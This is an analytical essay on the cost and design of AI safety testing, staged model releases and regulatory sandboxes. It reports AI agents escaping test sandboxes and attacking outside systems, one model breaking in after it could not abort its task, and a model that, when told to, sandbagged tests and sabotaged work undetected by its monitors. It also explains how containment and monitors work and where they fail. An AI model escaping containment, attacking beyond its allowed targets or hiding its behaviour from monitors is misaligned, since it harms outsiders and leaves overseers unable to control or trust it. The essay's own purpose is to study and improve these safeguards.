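Stronger models also make the tests themselves more expensive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Recently disclosed flaws are free to obtain, but the next model's training data may include them too.

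Unpublished flaws avoid this problem, but testers told Axios that they cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 20 would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, before anyone builds a test around them. A responsible tester will also report each flaw to the software's maker so that it can be fixed, and will then need a new one for the next model. Keeping the flaw secret would save money but leave the software's users exposed. It would also make a leak more dangerous, because an agent that got out could use an attack that had no fix yet.

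### California's lawsuit

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and became a public nuisance. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

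The direct penalties may be small. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation and alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each time counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, half of what METR spent on API credits. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people affected. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to repay people who lost money, give up any profits from the practices and change how it works. An order to change how it tests could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

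OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Other developers' models did attack outsiders, but this doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored weeks of warning signs. The state's criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards during testing is weaker, since developers and a government institute all do this to find out what a model can do. A better complaint is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without adding enough other protection.

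A case like this gives developers a reason to spend more on containment, because they now bear some of the damage that would have fallen on outsiders. It could also discourage them from looking for incidents. Anthropic found attacks that the victims hadn't noticed and disclosed them publicly. If disclosure mostly brings lawsuits, a company's lawyers may prefer that it search less. Courts could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that look for incidents and report them than with those that don't, and California does accuse OpenAI of withholding information about its incidents.

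### New rules for running the tests

Anthropic now requires outside testers to follow a set of practices when they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and says it follows the same practices. AISI has made similar changes.

The first is to check the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model. Testers also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This takes engineering time and extra runs, and testers have to repeat it for each stronger model.

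Such trials alone can't show that an evaluation is securely contained. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs and the tester will accept a 5% chance that an agent escapes in at least one of them. The chance of escape on each run must then be below about 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 60,000 failed escape attempts, sixty times as many runs as the evaluation itself. An agent that is trying to escape should find a gap more often than one busy with another task, so fewer attempts may be enough, but nobody knows how many fewer. Testers therefore have to rely partly on the design of the test environment. OpenAI, for example, has arranged its research network so that breaking one barrier shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

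Testers should also make sure that each task can be solved within the rules. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents tend to look elsewhere, and faulty instructions led some of AISI's agents to conclude that they had no legitimate way to succeed. The most convincing check is to have a skilled person solve the task. At $100 an hour, checking 100 tasks that take 16 hours each costs $160,000. If the test already has human baselines, the tester has already paid for this check. Giving the agent a way to give up costs almost nothing. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

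The cheapest practice is to write down what the agent may and may not attack. Anthropic recommends phrasing these limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions of the setting, such as "You do not have internet access". If the machines are set up wrongly, an order still applies, but a false description encourages the agent to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented its incidents. Such a list makes the test somewhat less realistic, because criminals don't give their agents one.

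Live monitoring is the most expensive practice because testers pay for it on every run. Unlike the filters on released models, the monitor needs the rules of the exercise so it can allow attacks on the artificial network and stop all others. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the run and alerts a person.

OpenAI checks every token a model produces with a simple detector and sends anything suspicious to larger models to investigate. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a $40,000 set of tests would cost $48,000 with monitoring. This is affordable. The monitoring cost rises in proportion to the amount of testing, so a more dangerous test doesn't automatically need more expensive monitoring.

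False alarms take up staff time. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the runs in Anthropic's first review, people would have to check about 1,400 false alarms to find six real attacks. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious and gives staff another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

An hour is far better than two and a half days, but agents work fast. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions in the July attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). That is at least 170 an hour on average, so a monitor that only raises an alarm could still allow a lot of damage. Blocking actions immediately is safer, but each false alarm ruins a test run.

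### Whether a sandbox can hold a stronger model

Most of the 2026 incidents are weak evidence about how strong sandboxes are, because Anthropic's and Meta's testers had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had opened one on purpose. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, which seems right. For many testers, checking the connections is still the easiest improvement.

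OpenAI's July escape is more worrying because its agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. A sandbox is software, so it probably has such flaws, and a hacking test gives agents a reason to look for them. Agents that are better at hacking will find more. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in the software it was attacking, although the test was only about known ones. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its rebuilt containment, and reports that they escaped hardened environments and found new paths to the internet. Finding these gaps in a supervised exercise let OpenAI strengthen its defences, but the exercise can't show that none remain.

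Isolating agents from the internet may also not be enough if they can still reach each other. OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, but they exchanged messages through a shared system. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that email and shared documents could connect personal AI agents in much the same way, which would let an attack spread from one to the next.

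By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Extra safeguards help, but they may fail together, since one capable agent could look for weaknesses in all of them. A monitor much weaker than the agent may also be easy to mislead.

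Testers could have the model answer questions on a machine with no network. This would be much safer, but it would reveal little about what an agent can do with tools over many hours. Otherwise, they have to rely on the model to respect the test's limits even when it could break them. In simulated versions of the Hugging Face test, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. But a developer needs good evidence that a model will respect the limits before it can safely run a realistic test, and realistic tests are one of the main ways to get that evidence.

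## Staged release of AI models: users as the last test

After its own tests, a developer still doesn't know how a model will behave when millions of people use it. A staged rollout lets the developer find out gradually, much as California's permits do for driverless cars. Testing this way is cheap because users bring their own tasks and often pay to use the model, but they and the people around them are harmed when the model fails.

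### How quickly to let people in

A small first release will catch common failures but miss most rare ones. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 uses on average, and the developer doesn't know this. If the developer limits the first release to 10,000 uses, the mistake has only about a 10% chance of happening at all. With 300,000 uses the chance is about 95%, but the developer should then expect three harmful mistakes.

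The developer also has to decide how far to widen access after a stage in which nothing went wrong. Say that stage had u uses a day for t days. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/(ut). The developer now allows g times as many uses a day, and needs d days to notice a failure and stop the release. In those d days people use the model gud more times, so the expected number of further failures is at most about

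gud × 3/(ut) = 3gd/t

The u cancels out, so the size of the first stage doesn't matter here. What matters is how sharply the developer widens access, and how slowly it notices trouble compared with how long it has already watched. (The most recent days don't count towards t if a failure in them might not have come to light yet.)

| Increase in use (g) | Clean days before it (t) | Time to notice and stop (d) | Further failures, at most |
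|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 | 1 hour | 0.04 |
| 10 times | 30 | 1 day | 1 |
| 10 times | 30 | 30 days | 30 |
| 2 times | 30 | 30 days | 6 |

If each failure means a $50 refund, 30 failures cost $1,500 and the developer can reasonably go ahead. If each one wipes a company's database and costs $1 million, 30 failures cost $30 million. When failures do ten times as much damage, the developer can keep the expected harm the same by watching ten times longer before it widens access, or by noticing failures ten times faster. Noticing faster is usually better because it doesn't delay access.

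Staged release assumes that stopping the release limits the damage. If the first failure helps somebody make a dangerous virus, stopping afterwards achieves very little. The developer might not even hear about the failure, because a criminal who gets good advice won't complain as a customer who loses money would. Early users vetted by the developer will also include few criminals, so a first stage with no reported problems is weak evidence about misuse.

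### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The practice goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable English, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. So OpenAI at first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

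OpenAI hoped to learn whether people misused the smaller versions, and to give researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it had a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Neither finding was very reassuring. Spammers don't report their methods, and the smaller versions wrote worse text, so people who ignored them might still want the full model. OpenAI also had less reason to keep waiting, because in August two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing to train.

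Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was gradually increasing the capabilities available to the public, not the number of people with access. Later developers mostly kept their models on their own computers and let customers send requests, so they could control the number of users, monitor them and withdraw the model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends this approach, arguing that assessing models before and after release helps the company better understand hazards as they emerge in real use.

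### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

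The main purpose was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic thought the industry needed time to prepare, as Willison noted that day. The partners could also show Anthropic how the model performed on large, messy, real systems. But a bank's security team doesn't use the model to attack other banks, so Anthropic could learn little about misuse from this stage.

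Anthropic made the general release in June with a newer model, which it offered in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The safeguards on Fable 5 include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers pass the requests they flag to a weaker model. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the hacking safeguards removed.

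Anthropic justified the wider release mostly with evidence about these safeguards. It had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success implies a discovery rate below one per 333 hours of similar effort. That isn't much protection against the public, because 500 people each spending two hours a day would repeat the entire test daily and, at that upper limit, find three jailbreaks a day.

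The true rate may be far lower, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have stopped every jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them on a large scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. This is an attempt to reduce d in the formula, but customers lose some privacy. They also face false alarms. The safeguards interrupted just under 5% of sessions at first, and they blocked most biology and chemistry, harmless or not. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to announcements on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

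Because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, only a small vetted group had the version without hacking filters when the model's reckless behaviour in hacking tests came to light weeks later. Anthropic hadn't foreseen this benefit of the restriction.

### Astra

OpenAI began restricting Astra while it was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in August, besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI held back many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level in its safety rules. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands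 on the host computer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use the model's strongest hacking abilities, and other defenders were to get them later.

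Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the order was meant to give businesses a chance to deal with their vulnerabilities. A few days is little time for that, as large companies often need weeks to install an available fix. It is also too little time to learn much about rare failures, so OpenAI must have based its decision to release Astra widely almost entirely on tests it had already done.

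Some of those tests were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks should stop some of the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The simulation was far larger than most audits, but a kind of failure that never appeared in it could still occur once in 18,000 tasks, or about 55 times a day if customers gave Astra a million tasks a day.

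OpenAI therefore relies on monitoring after release as well. Its monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's task involves tools, and can stop a task automatically. For failures the monitors can detect, this cuts detection time from days or weeks to almost nothing. The monitoring uses significant computing power, according to OpenAI, and will interrupt some customers' legitimate work.

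Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, which is the weak point of this approach. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI hasn't seen much sign that the model does this unprompted, and its other tests suggest that Astra respects limits better than Sol did. Still, a developer that widens access quickly because it expects to notice problems quickly has less room for error if the model can hide them.

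### Dots

In September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the app. Each dot has its own computer and acts through the accounts its owner connects. It can, for instance, watch an internet bill for price rises and look for a better deal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that a separate check reviews a dot's actions before the dot takes them.

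On personal accounts, OpenAI first offered its always-on Dots agents only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). It tried Dots with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November and opened them to the rest on 2 December. OpenAI was more cautious with a payment feature, which it released gradually to American adults on Pro, who have to approve each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (OpenAI, 2026, *Release notes*).

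Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company limited access at first because Dots use a lot of computing and because it wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI said it expanded access in December because it had made Dots more efficient. Anthropic also cited limited capacity when it added Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages. A staged rollout can therefore reflect a shortage of chips as much as caution, and a developer that widens access because chips are available hasn't necessarily learned anything about safety.

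The quick expansion may well still be reasonable, because a typical failure does little harm and approving purchases keeps that harm small. But people on a $100 plan probably know more about AI than people on a $20 plan, so safe use of Dots by the first group may not predict safe use by the second.

Some failures also depend on how many agents there are. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would let them write to one another. A cryptographer warned after the Hugging Face attack that this might let an attack spread from one dot to the next. Having ten times as many agents creates about a hundred times as many pairs that could interact. A small first stage can't test for these failures, whatever the failure rate of a single dot.

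### What users have agreed to

Drug trials require informed consent and an ethics board's approval, but people who try a new model have usually only clicked through terms of service. Developers can reply that nobody has to use a chatbot, that the risk to most users is small, and that people take a similar risk when they buy a new phone. Patients also take newly approved drugs whose rare side effects are still unknown.

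That answer is fair for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but weaker for an agent whose actions affect other people. If a dot sends a confidential file to the wrong address, it may harm colleagues and clients who never signed up. The user's own choice can also be limited. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so an employee may encounter them because an employer didn't switch them off.

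Developers could tell early users which failures they are still looking for, and pay for the damage when a test goes wrong. This would be easier than getting the full consent required in medical trials for every software update, which would be unreasonable to expect. Paying for damage would also give developers a reason not to widen access too fast.

### When a release can't be undone

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June launch and later restored them. Techzine reports that the company had received a directive from Washington to block access. Anthropic could comply because the models ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. If it had published the weights, the files that make up the model, people could have kept running their copies.

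Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't stop a failure it notices, so d has no limit. Testing a hosted version first only partly helps, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards that made it safe. People who favour publishing reply that outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, and that others will soon build something similar, as happened with GPT-2. Both points are sound, and for a weak model they may be enough to justify publishing. But for a model that can find unknown flaws in most software, even a few months' delay before others catch up would give defenders valuable time.

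### Harm before the first release

A more basic objection is that a staged rollout may start too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful model can harm outsiders before then, while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps even during training.

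Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. METR still wants models tested before release. It also wants tests before a company's own staff use a model widely, better forecasts of the next model's abilities, tighter security and monitoring, and more public disclosure.

OpenAI already had such a rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical level, whether or not the company means to release it. But Astra was the first model rated critical, so the rule didn't cover the models that attacked Hugging Face. A rule that depends on a threshold fails if the company recognises the danger too late, or if a model below the threshold can already do serious harm.

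Since then OpenAI has treated its own staff more like a first stage of users. Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and monitoring on site. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot is much more restrictive.

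### A waiting period between models

Internal use matters most when the model is helping to build its successor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. In November 2026, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law under which a developer with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The essay also proposed mandatory outside testing.

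The wait would cost less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because researchers could carry on with the old model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, W days of work with the old model would have taken W/s days with the new one. The delay is therefore

W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
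| 1.25 times | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 48 days | 72 days |

If the next model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a 45-day delay would cost the developer about $1.5 billion, more than any test described so far. Users would also wait longer for the next model's improvements. The cost of a delay rises with how much AI contributes to research. It is highest when AI contributes so much that a hidden fault in one model could spread quickly to the next, which is probably also when a delay is most worthwhile.

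If the law binds every leading developer, none of them loses ground to the others. A foreign rival that ignores the law gains 72 days in the table's worst case, and can gain that much again each time a much stronger model is released. A rival several months behind would still be behind after one wait, but might catch up after three.

Sixty days is ample for most current tests, including METR's measurements of time horizons. But the extra time helps only if the testers have access and somebody reads the records. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins, so a 90-day wait would have ended months before anyone knew about it.

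## Laws for trying out high-risk AI under supervision

Developers of chatbots and agents mostly decide for themselves how fast to widen a release and how much to tell its first users. Companies that try out AI for hiring, lending or border control in the European Union will have less freedom. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes many such uses as high-risk and will require companies to check and document these systems before selling them. The Act also lets companies test a system on real people first, either in a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises and advises them, or in their own live trial under an approved plan.

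### Inside an EU sandbox

Each member state must set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Under the current rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company developing the system agrees a plan with the authority, which can include supervised testing in real conditions. The authority helps the company find the risks, test its safeguards and work out what the law requires. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use in the formal check that a high-risk system must pass before sale.

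The main legal relief is that a company following the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the AI Act during the project. It still has to pay for any damage the experiment does to others, and the authority can halt the testing if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

This relief is worth more to big companies. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher and small ones whichever is lower. A startup with €2 million in sales therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with €2 billion risks up to €60 million. The startup probably gains more from the free legal advice.

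Data protection law still applies inside a sandbox, but WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes Article 59 as an exception to the general principle. The article lets a company reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the new system serves a substantial public interest, such as health or transport safety, and anonymous data wouldn't do. The company must keep the data in a separate environment, may not use them to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete them afterwards. This exception could make some tests more realistic, though an ordinary AI office assistant probably wouldn't qualify.

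### Live trials outside a sandbox

The act allows trials outside sandboxes to speed up development, but adds guarantees because the trials could affect people's lives, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* lists the conditions. The company must send the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, location, participants and length. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. The company must also register the trial in an EU database and put qualified people in charge. Companies from outside the EU need a legal representative there.

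Participants must give informed consent, as patients do in a drug trial. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* (Mishcon de Reya) requires the company to explain the trial's purpose and any likely inconvenience before they consent. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can have their data deleted.

Consent protects people but may make the results less realistic. Job applicants who agree to let an experimental program assess them may be more confident, or better qualified, than those who refuse. Some may agree only because they suspect that refusing would hurt their chances, even if they are told it won't.

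Police forces can skip consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. A system that flags suspects could hardly meet this condition if officers acted on its flags, so in practice police would have to run it in shadow mode.

Article 60 requires that the system's decisions can be reversed and disregarded in every trial. This is the most useful of the safeguards, because it reduces the harm from a failure (H in the formula n = 3H/r) and so the number of clean trials needed. But some decisions are harder to reverse than others. A bank can reconsider a loan application a week later, but an employer can't offer a wrongly rejected candidate a job that somebody else has taken. The employer would have to keep the post open or let a person make the real decision, and then the trial would show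 less about what the system would do on its own.

A trial can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Six months is long enough to find common faults. For example, an employer that receives 200 applications a day could test the system on 25,000 applications in 125 working days. If the system makes no serious mistakes, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that its rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 8,300.

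Discrimination is harder to find because it shows up only when somebody compares groups. Suppose the system shortlists 20% of one group and 18% of an equally qualified second group. Under the standard formula for trial size, detecting that gap reliably takes about 6,200 applicants from each group. The employer's 25,000 applications are enough if the groups are equal in size, but not if the second group makes up only a tenth of the applicants. Slow harms, like the missed cancers in the Swedish breast-screening trial, may not appear until the trial is over.

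If something goes seriously wrong, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the trial. It needs a procedure for recalling the system, and inspectors can visit without warning. The company is liable for damage under existing EU and national law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case. In some countries, an injured person may therefore have to show that the company was at fault, using evidence held mostly on the company's computers.

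### Cars, trains and other things that can't be undone

Article 60 originally covered trials of AI for uses such as hiring and policing. A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI extended it to AI built into certain regulated products, including toys, lifts and medical devices, though medical devices also have their own trial rules.

Under the Omnibus, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets member states set up their own frameworks for live trials of another group of products, which includes cars, trains and aircraft. These frameworks must provide for an agreed plan, consent, the right to withdraw, incident reports and liability, but they don't have to require that the system's decisions be reversible.

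That omission was probably unavoidable, since a car's decision not to brake can't be reversed. But it means that the trials where a failure is most likely to kill someone lack the condition that did most to limit harm. Passengers' consent doesn't make up for this, because pedestrians crossing the road won't have given theirs. National authorities will therefore need other ways to limit the harm, such as California's restrictions on speeds and roads.

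### Late sandboxes and disputed costs

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The Omnibus moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the main duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

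Under the old timetable, a country could have opened its sandbox on the day that companies had to start complying. Companies will now have at least four months between the two dates. That is still tight, because the 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 58*, which the Omnibus has since amended, gives authorities three months to answer an application. A company that applied on the day a new sandbox opened might have only one month left to test before it had to comply. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), lists timing among the problems that researchers have found, along with poor design and differences between countries.

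Progress has been uneven. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, while Germany's regulator has practised with a simulated one. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the act for the Commission, must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes. Counting them can mislead, because some sandboxes only give legal advice and never test a product. Even if all 27 member states matched Spain's 12 systems, the sandboxes would hold only 324 at a time. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies a lack of capacity as one of three main challenges, along with coordinating the authorities and making the sandboxes attractive to companies.

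Small firms could take part free under the 2024 text, apart from exceptional costs, but they still have to pay their own staff to write the plan and answer the authority's questions. The public pays for the supervisors. Britain's AI Airlock for medical AI, for example, may cost about £170,000 a year for each product.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the act itself differ widely. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and checking that the system met them would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, claimed the same year that a small firm could pay up to €400,000.

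Both figures came from the same study for the Commission. Most of the gap is the cost of setting up a quality management system, a company's written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, which the study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000. A startup without such procedures may face a bill close to the think tank's figure. A maker of medical devices already needs them, so its extra cost should be much closer to the Commission's. A company also pays the setup cost only once, so even €330,000 spread over ten products comes to €33,000 each. Both estimates predate the final text of the act, so they are more useful for understanding the disagreement than for setting a budget.

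### Britain's financial sandbox

The idea of a regulatory sandbox began in British financial technology in 2016, according to research that Marcelin cites. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, let companies try new products on a limited number of real customers. The FCA could give them a restricted licence, explain how a rule applied to them, waive some of its own rules, or promise not to take action over the test.

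The FCA reviewed the first year in 2017. It had received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms were able to test. About 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group went on to launch more widely. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have since compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later, and found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% over the next two years. This is better evidence than the launch rate, because the FCA chose firms it thought promising and many of them would have launched anyway.

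More investment doesn't show that customers were safe. For that, the FCA could mainly point to the safeguards it designed for each test. When firms tried out automated financial advice, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee the full amount and refund customers if it went missing, which puts the cost of failure on the firm that profits from the test. These protections are sensible, but the tests were small. If a firm tries a product on 500 people and none of them loses money, up to 0.6% of later customers could still lose money, or 6,000 people out of a million.

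The FCA extended the approach in 2025 with AI Live Testing, for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with customers. The regulator and a technical partner help the firms decide how to test and monitor the system, but the firms remain responsible for following the rules. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. Beginning with banks makes sense because their systems affect millions of people. But the banks also have large compliance departments, so their experience may not be much help to a ten-person startup.

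In October 2025 the British government proposed going further with an AI Growth Lab. Companies in fields such as health, transport and professional services would apply for a licence to test AI while the government temporarily relaxed particular rules. If a test worked, ministers could make the change permanent. The government said it would not relax rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protection or intellectual property, and that if companies broke the terms it would stop their tests and fine them. These exclusions are reassuring, but many of the rules that slow the use of AI in hospitals are safety rules, so the Lab may be least useful for the most expensive tests.

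### American proposals to suspend the rules

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for exemptions from federal regulations. The White House's science office would run the scheme and send each request to the agencies that enforce the relevant rules. The agencies would have 90 days to respond, and the office could treat silence as agreement. An exemption would last two years, with renewals for up to ten.

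A ten-year exemption would last ten times as long as the longest trial under Article 60, which makes it closer to a change in the law than to an experiment. A company could replace its model dozens of times in that period. The exemption would also change the rules, whereas an EU sandbox leaves the AI Act's duties in place and only waives fines for good-faith mistakes.

Some states already offer exemptions from their own rules. In January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a startup, use AI to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1.2%, which could still mean up to 120 errors in the next 10,000 renewals. A mistake with a mild skin cream matters much less than one with a blood thinner, so a sensible scheme would check more renewals for riskier drugs.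 For a class where only one error in 10,000 is tolerable, doctors would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a mistake.

### Who gains from a sandbox

The best argument for sandboxes is that they let many companies share the cost of answering a legal question. Suppose 100 companies would each pay lawyers €20,000 to find out how the AI Act applies to the same kind of hiring software. If one sandbox project settles the question and the authority publishes its answer, the other 99 companies could save nearly €2 million between them. The authority also learns how the software works before it has to enforce the law on it.

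EU companies can keep much of this knowledge to themselves. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons learned, but a competitor may need more detail. An authority that gives a company public help and a waiver of fines in a sandbox could reasonably ask it to publish its results, with trade secrets removed.

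Critics worry that the authority becomes too close to the companies it helps. Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI". An official who has spent a year helping a company fix its product may find it hard to stop the test. Other authorities must also take the exit report "positively into account". Firms may also look for the country with the most lenient sandbox. These risks seem modest in the EU because the company still has to pass the formal check and compensate anyone it harms. The SANDBOX Act is riskier because an agency that lacks the staff to answer in time could lose the power to enforce its own rules.

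Automatic approval stops a slow regulator from holding up a harmless product indefinitely. It is a reasonable rule for a six-month trial with reversible decisions, but a poor one when a failure could kill people. Congress abolished it for new drugs in 1962.

Sandboxes reduce legal uncertainty and can shorten the wait for permission, but they don't reduce the number of failure-free trials a company needs. Running those trials is the expensive part of testing for rare and severe failures.

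### Testing or approval before release

Other proposals in Washington would add checks before companies can use or sell their strongest models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

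| | Who tests or checks | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Probably the developer | The new regulator, by refusing approval | As long as approval takes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the company | Probably taxpayers, unless Congress sets fees | The Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal use and before release |
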